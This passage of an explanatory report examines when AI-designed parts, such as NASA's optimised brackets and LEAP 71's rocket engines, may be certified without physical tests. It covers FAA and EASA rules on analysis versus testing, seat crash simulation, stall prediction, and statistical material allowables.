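# When AI-Designed Components May Skip Physical Testing in Safety-Critical Engineering

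## What physical tests establish and why AI design puts pressure on them

Safety-critical engineering is the design of things whose failure can kill people, such as aircraft structures, rocket engines, medicines and the software that controls brakes or reactors. Before anyone depends on a new product, engineers supplement their calculations with physical tests, which are trials of the product itself in a laboratory, on a test stand, in flight, or in animals and human volunteers. A regulator then decides whether the product meets the safety rules that apply to it. A finding that it does is called certification, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it for American civil aircraft.

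Regulators have never required manufacturers to test everything. They sometimes let a manufacturer waive a test, which can mean replacing it with other evidence, such as a simulation, reducing its extent, for example from thirty specimens to three, or postponing it until after release and monitoring the product in service. These practices all developed around human designers. AI systems now do some of the designing, much faster than anyone can test the results.

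In this report, an AI-designed component is a part, material, drug or program whose form an AI system mainly chose. The component itself need not contain any AI. An aluminium bracket shaped by an algorithm contains none, and the concern is whether anyone has good reason to think its shape will hold. A camera system that uses a neural network to recognise runways does contain AI, even if human engineers designed all of it, and it raises the different concern of how it will behave in flight.

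### Three kinds of AI designer

The most mature kind of AI design is optimisation, which software vendors sell as "generative design". Ryan McClelland, a research engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, has used it for years and describes the steps in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (2023). The engineer enters the loads, the material, a target mass, the surfaces where the part must attach and the regions it must stay out of. The software fills the available space with small cubes, calculates the stress in each one, deletes cubes that carry little load, and repeats until the shape meets the requirements. It then wraps a smooth surface around what is left, and the resulting parts look like bones. McClelland said in create's *How NASA uses generative design to triple component strength* that this is not generative AI in the sense that language models are, and some readers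 will doubt that it is AI at all. For testing, the label matters less than the fact that no person drew the shape.

Learned generators, by contrast, are neural networks that train on many existing designs or molecules and then generate new ones, much as an image generator produces pictures. They are common in the search for new drugs and materials, where nobody can write down the physics in a form an optimiser could use.

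Language-model agents take a request in ordinary words and operate other engineering software to fulfil it. Holmes's *Text-to-spaceship* describes a system in which a NASA engineer talks through what a part has to do, the language model turns the conversation into a standard input file, and a topology optimiser (the cube-deleting software above) designs the part. Similar agents also write a great deal of code. Reim's *NASA Tests AI's Ability To Engineer A Spaceship* reports that a small NASA group is now trying out teams of agents that start from a couple of sentences.

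### A bracket for a balloon telescope

Goddard calls its optimised parts "evolved structures". An early one is a bracket that holds a small steering mirror on the back of EXCITE, a telescope carried by a high-altitude balloon to study giant planets around other stars. The conference paper *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2022) lists the requirements. The bracket had to weigh about 0.2 kg and survive a jolt of ten times gravity when the parachute opens. Its lowest natural frequency had to be above 100 Hz so that the refrigerators cooling the instrument would not make the bracket resonate.

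Two engineers spent two days on four versions. The last met the requirements, but no shop could readily make it. With the optimiser, one engineer spent about half an hour entering the requirements, the software ran for about an hour, and it produced one design for milling from solid metal and one for 3D printing, both easy to make. (As a contest between people and software this is thin evidence. It concerns one part, and McClelland did the stress analysis for the human side.)

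Verification means checking that a calculation or program does what its specification says. For the bracket, an analyst might rerun the stress simulation with smaller elements to see whether the result changes, then compare the simulated bracket with the list of requirements. All of this is done on a computer. The milled design passed comfortably, with a simulated lowest frequency of 147 Hz.

Validation means checking a model or a product against the real world, which in this case requires making the bracket and shaking it. Goddard shook three versions, and the lowest frequency of each was within 3% of the prediction. The strength predictions were much less accurate. When the team loaded brackets until they broke, they generally failed at loads more than 200% above the predictions. The simulation had also rated the printed design as stronger, but the milled part was significantly stronger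 than the printed ones. McClelland plausibly suggests that these errors arose because the analysis used the highest stress at any single point, which is conservative, and took its figures for the printed metals from manufacturers' data sheets.

Both surprises were harmless here, and underestimating strength is much better than overestimating it. But the same simulation that predicted vibration extremely well ranked the designs in the wrong order for strength, and no amount of verification would have revealed the difference. An engineer who had tested the brackets for vibration but skipped the load test would have trusted the model too much.

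EXCITE made a test flight from New Mexico on 31 August 2024, and Rehm, Altermatt and colleagues report in *The EXoplanet Climate Infrared TElescope (EXCITE)* (2026) that the team is preparing for a long flight over Antarctica. It is unclear which of the optimiser's parts were aboard in 2024. The method has spread at NASA, where Holmes counts more than 60 applications. McClelland's abstract for a June 2026 seminar in NASA's *AI/ML STIG Lecture Series* (2026) describes going "from balloon brackets to full payload designs".

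### Rocket engines from a computer model

LEAP 71, a Dubai company, designs rocket engines with software called Noyron. Payload's *Can computers and Russian engineers build a reusable rocket in Dubai* describes the company as a two-person firm. Aspire Space (2026), a launch company that plans to fly one of the engines, describes Noyron as a deterministic system that encodes physics, engineering logic and production methods, and generates designs ready for manufacture without manual design steps. Noyron is not a neural network of the familiar kind.

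The first Noyron engine, a 3D-printed copper thruster with 5 kilonewtons of thrust, fired at Westcott in England on 14 June 2024. TCT Magazine's *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test* (2024) reported from the site. The engine completed every planned run, according to *LEAP 71's AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test*. It also stayed cooler than LEAP 71 had expected, so the company revised Noyron's thermal models and moved on to a much harder design, an aerospike. An aerospike replaces the usual bell-shaped nozzle with a central spike, which sits in exhaust at up to 3,500°C. The engine fired at the first attempt that December but ran hotter than intended, according to TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully hot fire tests additively manufactured aerospike engine*. The company did not risk another run and planned to cut the engine in half to inspect it.

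Two 20-kilonewton methane engines followed, one with a bell nozzle and one an aerospike. Both went from specification to first firing in under three weeks. The bell-nozzle engine reached steady operation. *LEAP 71 Successfully Tests Two Fully 3D Printed Methane Rocket Engines* reports that the aerospike reached its intended pressure but fired only once because of start-up trouble. By March 2026 a manufacturer in Shanghai had printed the engine meant for Aspire Space's rocket, a 200-kilonewton aerospike. Aspire Space says the earlier firings "validated the core design approach" at smaller sizes. That is a fair claim about those sizes, but the new engine has ten times the thrust of the engines in those firings and is made of a nickel alloy instead of copper. The company scheduled the new engine's first firing for later in 2026, and no public report of one had appeared by early December.

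### What a test can reveal

A physical test can bring four different sorts of trouble to light, and they call for different remedies.

A physical test can reveal an error in the model. For example, the aerospike design relied on a calculation of how heat would flow through the spike, but the engine ran hotter than the company intended. More simulation with the same equations would have repeated the mistake.

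Another is variation in manufacture. Parts made from the same design file differ from the design and from one another, and printed metal parts are especially prone to this. McClelland warns that the same part in the same material can differ in strength from one supplier to the next, depending on the printing machine and its software. A designer, human or AI, could get every equation right and still be wrong about the manufactured part.

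Tests also expose conditions that nobody modelled. During EXCITE's 2024 flight, the aluminium housing around some bearings contracted, presumably in the cold of the stratosphere, and restricted the telescope's ability to tilt, according to Universe Today's *The Balloon Mission Raising the Bar for Exoplanet Science*. Nobody has said that an AI designed the housing, but the lesson applies whoever designed it. Contraction in the cold is well understood, but it is hard to remember to check for it at every fit in a machine.

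The last is a wrong requirement, where the part meets a specification that is itself mistaken. EXCITE's bracket is close to an example. The rule was "above 100 Hz", to keep the bracket clear of the refrigerators' vibration. Rehm and colleagues give the running frequencies of the two refrigerators as 45 and 49 Hz, but machines like these also vibrate at multiples of their running frequency. Three times 49 is 147 Hz, the predicted lowest frequency of the milled bracket. A bracket could therefore meet the written rule easily and still sit on a frequency that the rule existed to avoid. No harm seems to have come of it. The refrigerators' electronics suppress vibration at those multiples, and the team measured no ill effect on the telescope's aim. The team had to measure this on the assembled instrument because the optimiser was given only the 100 Hz limit.

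AI design probably makes this last kind of trouble more important. McClelland lists "garbage in, garbage out" among the pitfalls, though he says human designs have the same problem and are no more robust against loads nobody planned for. But he also notes that experienced engineers have a trained sense of what "looks right", and that sense is of little use for parts that look like alien bones. The requirements are no longer purely human work either. According to *create*, NASA uses generative AI to help break a mission's goals down into requirements for each part.

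### Testing a design and testing an item

Engineers distinguish qualification tests from acceptance tests. The manufacturer runs qualification tests on a few representative specimens, often at loads well beyond those expected in service, to determine whether the design is sound. These tests are meant mostly to catch errors in the model and conditions it missed. Every item goes through acceptance tests before delivery to check that it was made as designed, mainly to catch variation in manufacture.

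In June 2025 NASA and L3Harris (2025) fired the first newly built flight version of the RS-25, the engine that once powered the space shuttle. Although they knew the design very well, they ran an acceptance test because the factory now used different manufacturing techniques and several upgraded components. Whether qualification requires physical testing is more debatable. Even The Aerospace Corporation's *Evaluation and Test Requirements for Liquid Rocket Engines* (2025) includes guidance on qualification by analysis.

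The distinction matters for AI design because a manufacturer pays for qualification once per design. A factory that makes ten thousand identical brackets pays only once. But NASA's *Generative Design* describes evolved structures as "specialized, one-off parts", and if every part is a new design, each one needs its own qualification.

### What a run of passes proves

Suppose that n trials all pass. How often might the component still fail?

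Call the unknown chance of failure in any one trial p. The chance of passing one trial is then 1 − p, and if the trials are independent the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a clean run unlikely, so a clean run counts against high values of p. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the solution of

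(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. With n = 30 it is 10% (the exact equation gives 9.5%), so a component that passes thirty tests in a row could still fail almost one time in ten. With n = 1,000 the bound is 0.3%, which might be acceptable for a rocket engine but would be far too high for a part on every airliner. The shortcut breaks down for a single trial, where the exact equation gives p = 0.95. One successful firing therefore shows that an engine can work but provides almost no information about how often it will.

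The derivation assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Thirty brackets printed from one bad batch of powder are closer to one trial than to thirty. A bearing housing could pass a thousand tilts in a warm hangar and still jam at altitude, and the formula would still give 0.3%.

Engineers usually do more than count passes. Goddard loaded its brackets until they failed, and learned from a handful of parts how far the breaking point was from the expected load. Testing to failure gives much more information than a pass does, but only about the kinds of load the testers thought to apply.

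### Why the pressure is growing

Testing has not sped up along with design. In McClelland's comparison of the old and new processes at Goddard, the time from requirements to finished parts falls from months or years to hours or days, but inspection and qualification still follow. The imbalance is greater for LEAP 71. Noyron produces a design in seconds or minutes, and printing the 200-kilonewton engine took 289 hours. Aspire Space then had to plan for acceptance checks, a dedicated test stand and a firing campaign months away. A few weeks of testing added little to the schedule when design was the slow step, but they can now take up most of it.

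The people building AI-designed components still want to test them. Fast design also makes it easier to test early and try again, and LEAP 71 says it fired a new engine about every four weeks for 18 months. *LEAP 71 Successfully Tests Two Fully 3D Printed Methane Rocket Engines* quotes the company's co-founder, Lin Kayser, as saying that such firings yield "crucial data that can only be obtained in the real world". But the company also told Davies of TCT Magazine that Noyron now delivers "first-time-right" kerosene engines, which a customer in a hurry could easily take as a reason to test less.

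Government officials also want faster certification. On 30 September 2026 the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said that the country risked falling behind China unless regulators shortened their timelines. He said he wanted aviation to stay safe, "but can we move faster?" *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) notes that Boeing's 737 MAX 7 won certification in August after more than eight years, and that the larger 777X is more than five years behind its original schedule. A bill before Congress would make the FAA publish a certification plan and expected time ranges for air taxis and similar craft, according to *Congress Targets AAM Certification Timelines* (Ryan, 2026). While Duffy was calling for speed, however, the FAA was holding back another Boeing model, the 737 MAX 10, over a software problem, according to *USA wollen neue Verkehrsflugzeuge schneller zertifizieren*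 on the German trade site airliners.de.

In June 2026 the FAA proposed modernising its rules for large aircraft and their engines. Approvals can take years and require substantial testing and data (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*), and the FAA hopes to cut time and cost partly by bringing its requirements closer to Europe's. Public comment closed on 24 September, and there is no date yet for a final rule. Ryan's account of the proposal does not mention AI-designed parts, and much of the proposal seems aimed at reducing paperwork. However, one change is relevant to such parts because the FAA wants to write into the regulations the exemptions and special conditions that it already grants often. Until now applicants have had to argue for each of these case by case, almost always for designs by human engineers. Once they are in the rules, they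 will be available to every applicant, including those with AI-designed parts.

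## When analysis may replace a test on an aircraft structure

Under section 25.307 of the US federal aviation regulations, a manufacturer of large aircraft may establish a structure's strength by analysis instead of testing only if the structure is of a kind "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has an almost identical rule in *CS 25.301 Loads*. The basic intent of the American rule goes back to the early 1940s, when stress analysts worked with slide rules.

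### Limit load and ultimate load

The rule requires a structure to carry limit load, the largest load that engineers expect in service, without harmful permanent deformation. The structure must also carry ultimate load, which is limit load multiplied by a factor of safety (normally 1.5), for at least three seconds without breaking.

Take a wing that bends upward as the pilot pulls out of a dive. The regulations set a minimum limit load for this case, as a multiple n of the aircraft's weight:

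n = 2.1 + 24,000 / (W + 10,000)

Here W is the maximum take-off weight in pounds, and n may not be less than 2.5. The formula reaches 2.5 at 50,000 pounds, so the minimum is 2.5 for anything heavier, which includes nearly all jet airliners. Ultimate load is then 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 times the weight. To test for it, manufacturers put the aircraft in a rig, pull the wings up with cables to that load, and keep pulling until the wings snap, according to the journalist Keith Button in *Aerospace America* in 2022.

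Engineers express spare strength as a margin of safety, which is the strength divided by the required load, minus one. A part with a margin of zero only just passes, while one with a margin of 0.4 could carry 40% more than the required load.

The manufacturer can sometimes test to a lower load instead of skipping the test. The FAA's *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards* (2014), which last revised the rule, explains that the agency normally requires testing to ultimate load but may accept less when earlier, relevant tests support the analysis. One commenter feared that a manufacturer could test to 10% of limit load and claim compliance. The FAA replied that the test load must be high enough to verify how the structure behaves up to ultimate load. Another commenter wanted the FAA to replace "reliable" with "dependable and conservative", but the FAA kept "reliable" and left the details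 to separate guidance.

### How close the structure is to a tested one

The FAA's guidance is *Proof of Structure* (2014), Advisory Circular 25.307-1. An advisory circular describes a way of complying that the agency will accept, but manufacturers may propose another.

The manufacturer first places the structure in one of three classes. A "new" structure differs significantly from tested designs in its details, geometry, materials or load paths (the routes force takes through it), and analysis backed by earlier tests does not adequately predict its behaviour. A "similar new" structure uses concepts and materials comparable to those of a tested design. A "derivative" structure is nearly identical, including in its stress levels, to the structures on which engineers validated the analysis.

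In effect "new" is the default class, because a manufacturer has to justify using either of the others. The justification covers how accurate the analysis is, or how far it errs on the safe side. It also compares the structure with tested ones by external loads, internal stresses, design concept, material properties and how the structure bends and deforms. The manufacturer must also consider how high the loads went in the earlier tests and how far the structure's stresses exceed those tested.

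The class largely determines what evidence the FAA expects. For a new structure, the manufacturer normally supports its analysis with new tests to limit and ultimate load. For a similar new structure, earlier tests plus limited additional testing are usually enough. The FAA's example is a change in rib spacing that requires engineers to extensively rework a computer model. For a derivative, the earlier tests alone may be enough. Its example here is an aircraft that has become heavier, so engineers have thickened some elements and enlarged some fasteners but kept the materials and general geometry.

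A manufacturer can also rely on tests alone, for example when no reliable analysis exists. But the one specimen tested may be made of unusually strong metal, so the test loads have to be higher if the part is the only path for a flight load. The FAA accepts an extra factor of 1.15 for metals, which means the part must survive 1.5 × 1.15 = 1.725 times limit load.

Besides the class, the FAA considers what a failure would do to the aircraft and whether a heavy item could break loose and injure people in the cabin. It may also consider good service experience.

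In the circular, the FAA accepts standard engineering formulas as reliable where load paths are well defined. For complex structures, it considers finite element models, which calculate stress piece by piece, reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them. This condition is especially important for AI design because McClelland's optimisers at NASA rely on such models. A full-scale specimen has the same dimensions as the design, but it need not be a whole airframe. For a bracket, the test can be one bracket in a loading rig.

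### Two AI-designed brackets

Suppose an airliner has a machined aluminium bracket that supports heavy equipment, and the manufacturer tested the bracket to ultimate load years ago. An optimiser now produces a lighter replacement with five curved branches instead of two flat flanges. The equipment, bolt holes and alloy stay the same, so the new bracket is similar to the tested one in external loads and material.

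The bracket differs from the tested brackets in almost every other respect. Loads follow paths through its branches that no tested bracket had. The highest stresses occur at junctions those brackets lacked, and nobody has seen how such a shape bends or breaks. The manufacturer would struggle to argue that this is not a new structure, and should expect to test it to ultimate load. If the factory prints the bracket instead of machining it, the material is also different, and its assumed strength needs its own test evidence.

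If the manufacturer relies on the test alone, the extra factor of 1.15 applies unless the manufacturer can show that the other branches would take over the load if one broke. An optimiser that has removed all the lightly loaded material may well have left no branch strong enough to carry a neighbour's load as well as its own, even though the five branches look like separate load paths.

Suppose instead that the equipment has become 10% heavier. Another AI system keeps the old shape, thickens the flanges from 4.0 to 4.4 mm and chooses larger bolts. In simple tension, stress is force divided by cross-sectional area. The force and the area have both risen by 10%, so the stress is unchanged. This is very close to the FAA's example of a derivative, and the manufacturer could reasonably ask to skip the test.

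Changing only the thickness does not always lead to this result. Engineers usually ask an optimiser to save weight, so it is more likely to thin the flanges. Thinning them from 4 mm to 3 mm under the same load raises the tensile stress by a third, so the stress levels are no longer "nearly identical". A flange in compression may also buckle. A flat plate's buckling load varies with the cube of its thickness, so the thinner flange would buckle at (3/4)³, or about 42%, of the original's buckling load. The two brackets would look the same in a photograph, but the thinner one could buckle even if the original never came close to buckling.

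None of these steps depends on who designed the bracket. The FAA would require the same tests if a human engineer had sketched the branching version by hand. This seems right, because a bracket's strength depends on its shape, material and manufacture.

The company's experience does matter, however. The FAA says relevant experience with the analysis methods should be considered. When EASA decides whether a manufacturer must measure loads in flight, it looks partly at how well that manufacturer has predicted them before. Willem Doeland, a structures specialist at EASA, told Button that the agency also considers its past experience with the applicant and the applicant's software. Such experience belongs mainly to the people and programs that do the analysis, so a manufacturer that hands design to an AI system but keeps its stress engineers would still have most of it. If the same new AI system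 both designs and analyses the parts, the manufacturer has much less experience to cite.

An AI system could produce fifty small revisions in a week, each nearly identical to the one before, and end up with a design very different from any that has been tested. The FAA's definition of a derivative guards against this if officials apply it carefully, because a new design must be similar to the structures on which engineers validated the analysis. The fiftieth revision of a bracket therefore has to be close to a tested bracket, not just to the forty-ninth revision.

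### Simulated crash tests of seats

Aircraft seats have to pass crash tests with instrumented dummies. The FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (Advisory Circular 20-146A, 2018) sets out when a manufacturer may simulate a crash instead, and is unusually specific about how good the simulation has to be.

A baseline seat must first pass the physical crash tests. The manufacturer then models the seat and the dummy on a computer and compares the predictions with the test results. The critical peak loads on the floor, the belt loads, the load on the dummy's spine and the bending of critical members must agree with the test results within 10%, unless the FAA has agreed to other figures in advance.

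For blows to the head, engineers use the head injury criterion (HIC), which they calculate from the acceleration of the dummy's head during the impact:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × a^2.5

Here a is the average acceleration, in multiples of gravity, between the times t₁ and t₂ in seconds. The legal limit for the HIC is 1,000. An average of 80 g lasting 15 milliseconds gives a HIC of about 860. The simulated value has to be within 100 units of the measured one. Because the exponent magnifies errors in the average acceleration, an error of only about 4.5% changes a HIC of 850 by 100 units, if the duration is right.

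The FAA also allows for the fact that crash tests do not repeat exactly. Even in tightly controlled tests of seat cushions, the spine load typically varies by about 125 pounds either way. The FAA converts this 250-pound range into a standard deviation of about 42 pounds, which amounts to treating the range as six standard deviations. The legal limit is 1,500 pounds. To be 95% confident that the true load is below it, an engineer needs a result at least 1.645 standard deviations lower:

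1,500 − 1.645 × 42 ≈ 1,430 pounds

The FAA therefore recommends using only models that predict less than 1,430 pounds. The same reasoning gives a ceiling of 890 for the HIC. With an older type of dummy, the manufacturer also has to subtract from the ceiling any amount by which the model underestimated the real test. If the test measured 1,400 pounds and the model predicted 1,350, the ceiling falls by 50 pounds to 1,380.

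Some of the other conditions would be sensible for any AI-designed structure. The FAA separates validation from calibration, which means adjusting a model until it matches a test. Once engineers have tuned a model to one crash, its agreement with that crash is no reason to trust it on another. The FAA also won't accept a model that the manufacturer has validated only against another validated model. Tests of a four-legged seat cannot validate a model of a three-legged one. If nothing broke in any of the tests, they give little reason to believe the model could predict a failure.

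Even a validated model can support only changes to the tested seat, and the FAA limits how much strength those changes may remove. If a critical member of the baseline seat had a margin of safety of 0.4, it may lose at most a quarter of that, which leaves 0.3. A member with a margin of 0.8 may lose up to half, which leaves 0.4. After any reduction, the margin of a critical member should be at least 0.1. Any significant change to the material of the fittings that attach the seat to the floor, or to the way they transfer load, requires new crash tests.

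These limits would considerably restrict an optimiser, because it saves weight by removing spare strength. The manufacturer could still use one by crash-testing the most heavily stressed seat in a family and letting the AI system vary the others within the permitted margins.

### Antenna fairings

Some rules seem not to allow analysis in place of a test. Section 25.251 requires that an aircraft be "demonstrated in flight" to be free of dangerous vibration and buffeting (shaking caused by disturbed air). Airlines often want to add a satellite antenna to the roof of an already certified aircraft. The antenna's streamlined cover, called a fairing or radome, can disturb the airflow enough to put the original demonstration in doubt.

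Under EASA's *Vibration and Buffeting*, a company may install a large fairing without the usual flight demonstration if it meets a set of compensating conditions. EASA's *Equivalent Safety Finding on CS 25.251(b)* explains that the modified aircraft is as safe as before if an acceptable method shows that the original finding still holds. If the finding no longer holds, the company has to show compliance again directly.

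Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues report in *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* that both EASA and the FAA have accepted flow simulation for fairings, and that companies have certified large antenna installations by analysis since the early 2000s. EASA has said that the software must solve the full equations of fluid motion and treat turbulence robustly. The FAA has drafted a change to its *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* that covers analytical methods for the vibration rule.

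This is a relatively undemanding use of simulation. The engineer needs to check the airflow over the fairing for signs of trouble, such as shock waves or separation (where the flow breaks away from the surface), but doesn't have to calculate how violently the aircraft would shake. If the simulation shows trouble, the company can reshape the fairing or go back to flight testing.

### Near the stall

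Simulation is much less dependable once the airflow has separated from the wing. A wing produces more lift as its front edge tilts up, until the air can no longer follow the upper surface. The flow then separates and the wing stalls. Manufacturers need to know the maximum lift the wing reaches before it stalls, because this determines how slowly the aircraft can safely take off and how much runway it needs.

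The usual method of flow simulation, Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes (RANS), calculates an average flow and estimates the effect of turbulence. It works well for aircraft in cruise. Large eddy simulation (LES) calculates the larger swirls directly and estimates only the effect of the smaller ones. Juan Alonso, an aerospace professor at Stanford, told Button in 2022 that the two methods' predictions of maximum lift can differ by 10% to 15%, and that LES is more accurate.

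Lift is proportional to the square of airspeed, so the stalling speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the maximum lift coefficient (a measure of the wing's lift that leaves out speed and size). Overestimating the coefficient by 10% to 15% makes the predicted stalling speed about 5% to 7% too low. For an aircraft that stalls at 120 knots, the prediction would be 6 to 8 knots too low, which is dangerous because the aircraft could stall at a speed predicted to be safe.

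Large-eddy simulation (LES) took too much computing power for routine use when Alonso spoke. An ordinary Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes (RANS) simulation of a whole aircraft in cruise took two to four hours on 500 processor cores. An LES run of an extreme manoeuvre needed 10,000 to 100,000 cores to finish in a reasonable time. Alonso expected the computing power needed for LES to fall to that of RANS within five to ten years.

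EASA lists some loads that manufacturers typically cannot predict reliably, even with long experience of similar aircraft. These include loads on flaps and other high-lift devices, and the shaking of the tail in disturbed air. The list also includes "any unusual device". An AI-designed wingtip or flap of unfamiliar shape could easily count as one, and the manufacturer may then have to measure the loads in flight.

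### The Gulfstream crash and the A380 wing

Physical tests can be dangerous. In April 2011 Gulfstream was testing its new G650 business jet at Roswell, New Mexico. The company wanted to show that the aircraft could take off safely from a short runway after losing an engine, which required a low take-off speed. One of the pilots reduced the right engine to idle, as planned. The aircraft rose a few feet, the outer part of a wing stalled, and the right wingtip struck the runway. The aircraft slid into a concrete structure and caught fire, and all four people on board died.

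The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Gulfstream had not checked its target speeds with "a simulation or physics-based dynamic analysis". According to the board, such a check could have shown the company that the pilot could not take off safely at the target speed. Although simulation predicts stalls poorly, a fairly rough model can show that a planned take-off is too close to the limit, and Gulfstream needed that warning rather than an exact figure for maximum lift.

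A physical test of the Airbus A380's wings caught an error that analysis alone would have missed. In February 2006, Airbus bent the wings of a test airframe upward in Toulouse, and one broke at about 1.45 times limit load instead of the required 1.5. The prediction had been about 3% too optimistic. That is excellent accuracy for most engineering calculations, but the wing was still weaker than the rules required.

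Airbus strengthened the wing and, instead of repeating the test, used analysis informed by data from the break to show that the modified wing would carry ultimate load. EASA accepted this and certified the aircraft that December. The FAA's later circular allows the same decision. After a failure below ultimate load, the manufacturer has to find the cause, and the need for another test depends on how well the engineers understand the failure and whether the failed test can validate the analysis. The A380 was a good candidate because Airbus had a full-scale wing that had broken at a known place and load.

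Gulfstream should have simulated before its test, and Airbus was right to rely on analysis after one. Neither case gives much support for dropping the only full-scale test of a new design, and doing so would be riskier for an optimised structure. If the optimiser trims a part until its predicted margin is zero, a 3% error in the unsafe direction is enough to make it fail the requirement.

### How much confidence is enough

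Doeland's rule of thumb for derivatives of certified aircraft is that the need for testing grows "the further you move away from where you are comfortable with". Industry would like something more exact. If engineers could attach a reliable margin of error to each prediction, a regulator could decide whether the prediction was good enough while relying less on the design's similarity to older ones.

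The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) has organised a public exercise to work out how analysis could replace a test. Bekemeyer and colleagues, who include engineers from Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German Aerospace Center, described it in July 2025. Participants receive the geometry of a standard research airliner and add an antenna fairing about three metres long, fixed to the fuselage at nine points. They calculate the air pressure on the fairing in conditions from ordinary cruise to a dive at Mach 0.96 and the resulting loads on the attachments, then report the strength margin and its uncertainty. Results are due at a conference in January 2027.

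The task is deliberately easier than a real certification. The strength a fairing needs usually depends more on bird strikes, vibration and heat than on air loads. The organisers list 21 sources of uncertainty but ask participants to deal with only some. They leave out differences between the part as designed and as built, unknown problems, and rare events such as bird strikes. Engineers normally cover these with safety factors, and the organisers concede that real applications might still need physical tests for them.

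The exercise will not settle how much confidence a regulator should require, which the organisers say needs much more discussion with the authorities. Existing figures are far apart, but they measure different things. The FAA's ceilings for seats rest on 95% confidence, which concerns a single result in a crash that few seats will ever experience. Alonso told Button that a passenger might reasonably want an aircraft to meet its safety threshold 99.9999% of the time or better.

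Physical tests alone do not reach Alonso's figure either. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need about three million clean trials to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, and manufacturers typically break one airframe. The rest of the assurance comes from the safety factor of 1.5, cautious assumptions about loads, and decades of safe aircraft built under the same rules. Alonso accepts this and asks only that a simulation be as good as the flight test it replaces. This standard is fairer but hard to apply to an unfamiliar AI-designed structure, because the decades of safe service come from aircraft with more familiar shapes.

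Certification by analysis will probably spread slowly. Schaefer, Brekemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Development Strategies for Uncertainty Quantification to Enable Aircraft Certification by Analysis*, expected wider use between 2040 and 2050. They also identify shortages of test data and established procedures, so faster software would help with only part of the problem.

Learned models are likely to become part of this work. A surrogate model is a fast learned model that stands in for an experiment or a slow simulation. It could estimate the loads on a fairing in thousands of conditions, where an engineer could simulate only a few dozen. The AIAA organisers allow surrogates, but participants have to report the error that a surrogate adds and carry it through to the final answer. Alonso preferred to use machine learning to improve physical models rather than replace them. Under the FAA's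 standard for seats, a surrogate would also need its own crash-test data. Close agreement with the simulation it was trained on would not be enough, because the FAA does not accept one model as validation for another.

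## How materials are qualified and what computation can save

A stress analysis gives the load that each piece of a bracket or wing has to carry. Whether the piece holds also depends on the strength of the metal, which engineers determine almost entirely by breaking samples. They can usually rely on existing strength measurements when an AI system changes only the shape of a machined part, but often cannot when it proposes a new alloy or a part for 3D printing.

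### Allowables and how many samples they take

Two bars cut from the same metal ingot break at slightly different stresses, and bars from different ingots usually differ more because their chemistry and heat treatment are never quite the same. Designers therefore use an allowable, a strength value low enough that nearly all of the material exceeds it. At least 99% of the material exceeds an A-basis value, and at least 90% exceeds a B-basis value. Both have 95% confidence, meaning the method used to set them gives too high a value no more than one time in twenty.

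Section 25.613 of the US aviation regulations uses the same percentages for large aircraft. The designer must use the 99% value if an assembly would lose its structural integrity when a single member failed, but can use the 90% value if other members could take over the load. If an optimiser removes spare load paths, the designer may therefore have to assume the metal is weaker, which adds back some of the weight saved.

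The simplest way to set an allowable is to break n samples and use the strength of the weakest. This goes wrong for an A-basis value if no sample happens to come from the weakest 1% of the material, because the weakest sample is then too strong to represent it. As with a run of passed tests, the chance that all n samples miss the weakest 1% is 0.99^n, and 95% confidence requires it to be no more than 5%:

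0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The smallest sufficient number of samples is 299. For a B-basis value, replacing 0.99 with 0.9 in the same calculation gives 28.4, so 29 samples are enough. *Nonparametric Tolerance Limits*, a statistical table, lists such sample sizes, which hold for any continuous distribution of strengths.

Engineers can manage with fewer samples if they assume that strengths follow a bell curve. They then calculate

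allowable = mean − k × s

where s is the standard deviation of the samples and k is a factor that shrinks as the number of samples grows. For an A-basis value k is 3.98 with ten samples, 3.06 with thirty and 2.68 with a hundred, and it approaches 2.33 with an unlimited number. Suppose a steel averages 288 ksi (thousand pounds per square inch) with a standard deviation of 3 ksi. Ten samples would typically give an allowable of 276 ksi, thirty would give 279, a hundred would give 280, and perfect knowledge would give 281. So the price of testing ten samples is about 5 ksi, or less than 2% of the strength.

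With so few samples, the tests no longer show how weak the weakest metal is. Thirty samples include, on average, only 0.3 from the weakest 1%, so the engineer is assuming the shape of the tail. If one ingot in fifty has a flaw, a bell curve fitted to samples from the others will not account for it.

Samples from one heat (a batch of molten metal) also share its chemistry, so testing more samples per heat is a poor substitute for testing more heats. Suppose strength has a standard deviation of 2 ksi between heats and 2.2 ksi within a heat, for a combined standard deviation of about 3 ksi. Testing ten samples from each of three heats gives an average with a standard error of 1.2 ksi. Testing a thousand samples from each of those heats barely reduces that error, while testing ten samples from each of ten heats reduces it to 0.7 ksi.

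MMPDS, the American handbook of aerospace metals, specifies how many measurements a strength value requires and how many heats they must come from. *Probabilistic Property Prediction of Ultra High Strength Corrosion-Resistant Steel* (Jung and Tufts, 2007) explains that an A-basis strength takes 100 measurements from ten heats. A provisional "S-basis" value takes 30 measurements from three heats.

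### The pyramid and the recipe

Engineers organize physical tests into a test pyramid. The bottom layer consists of many tests on small samples called coupons. The next layers are fewer tests of elements such as bolted joints, then of larger pieces such as stiffened panels, and finally of one or two complete structures. Engineers get their statistics from coupons because breaking a hundred wings would be too expensive. They still need the upper layers for realism, because a coupon has no joints or sharp corners and carries load in only one direction.

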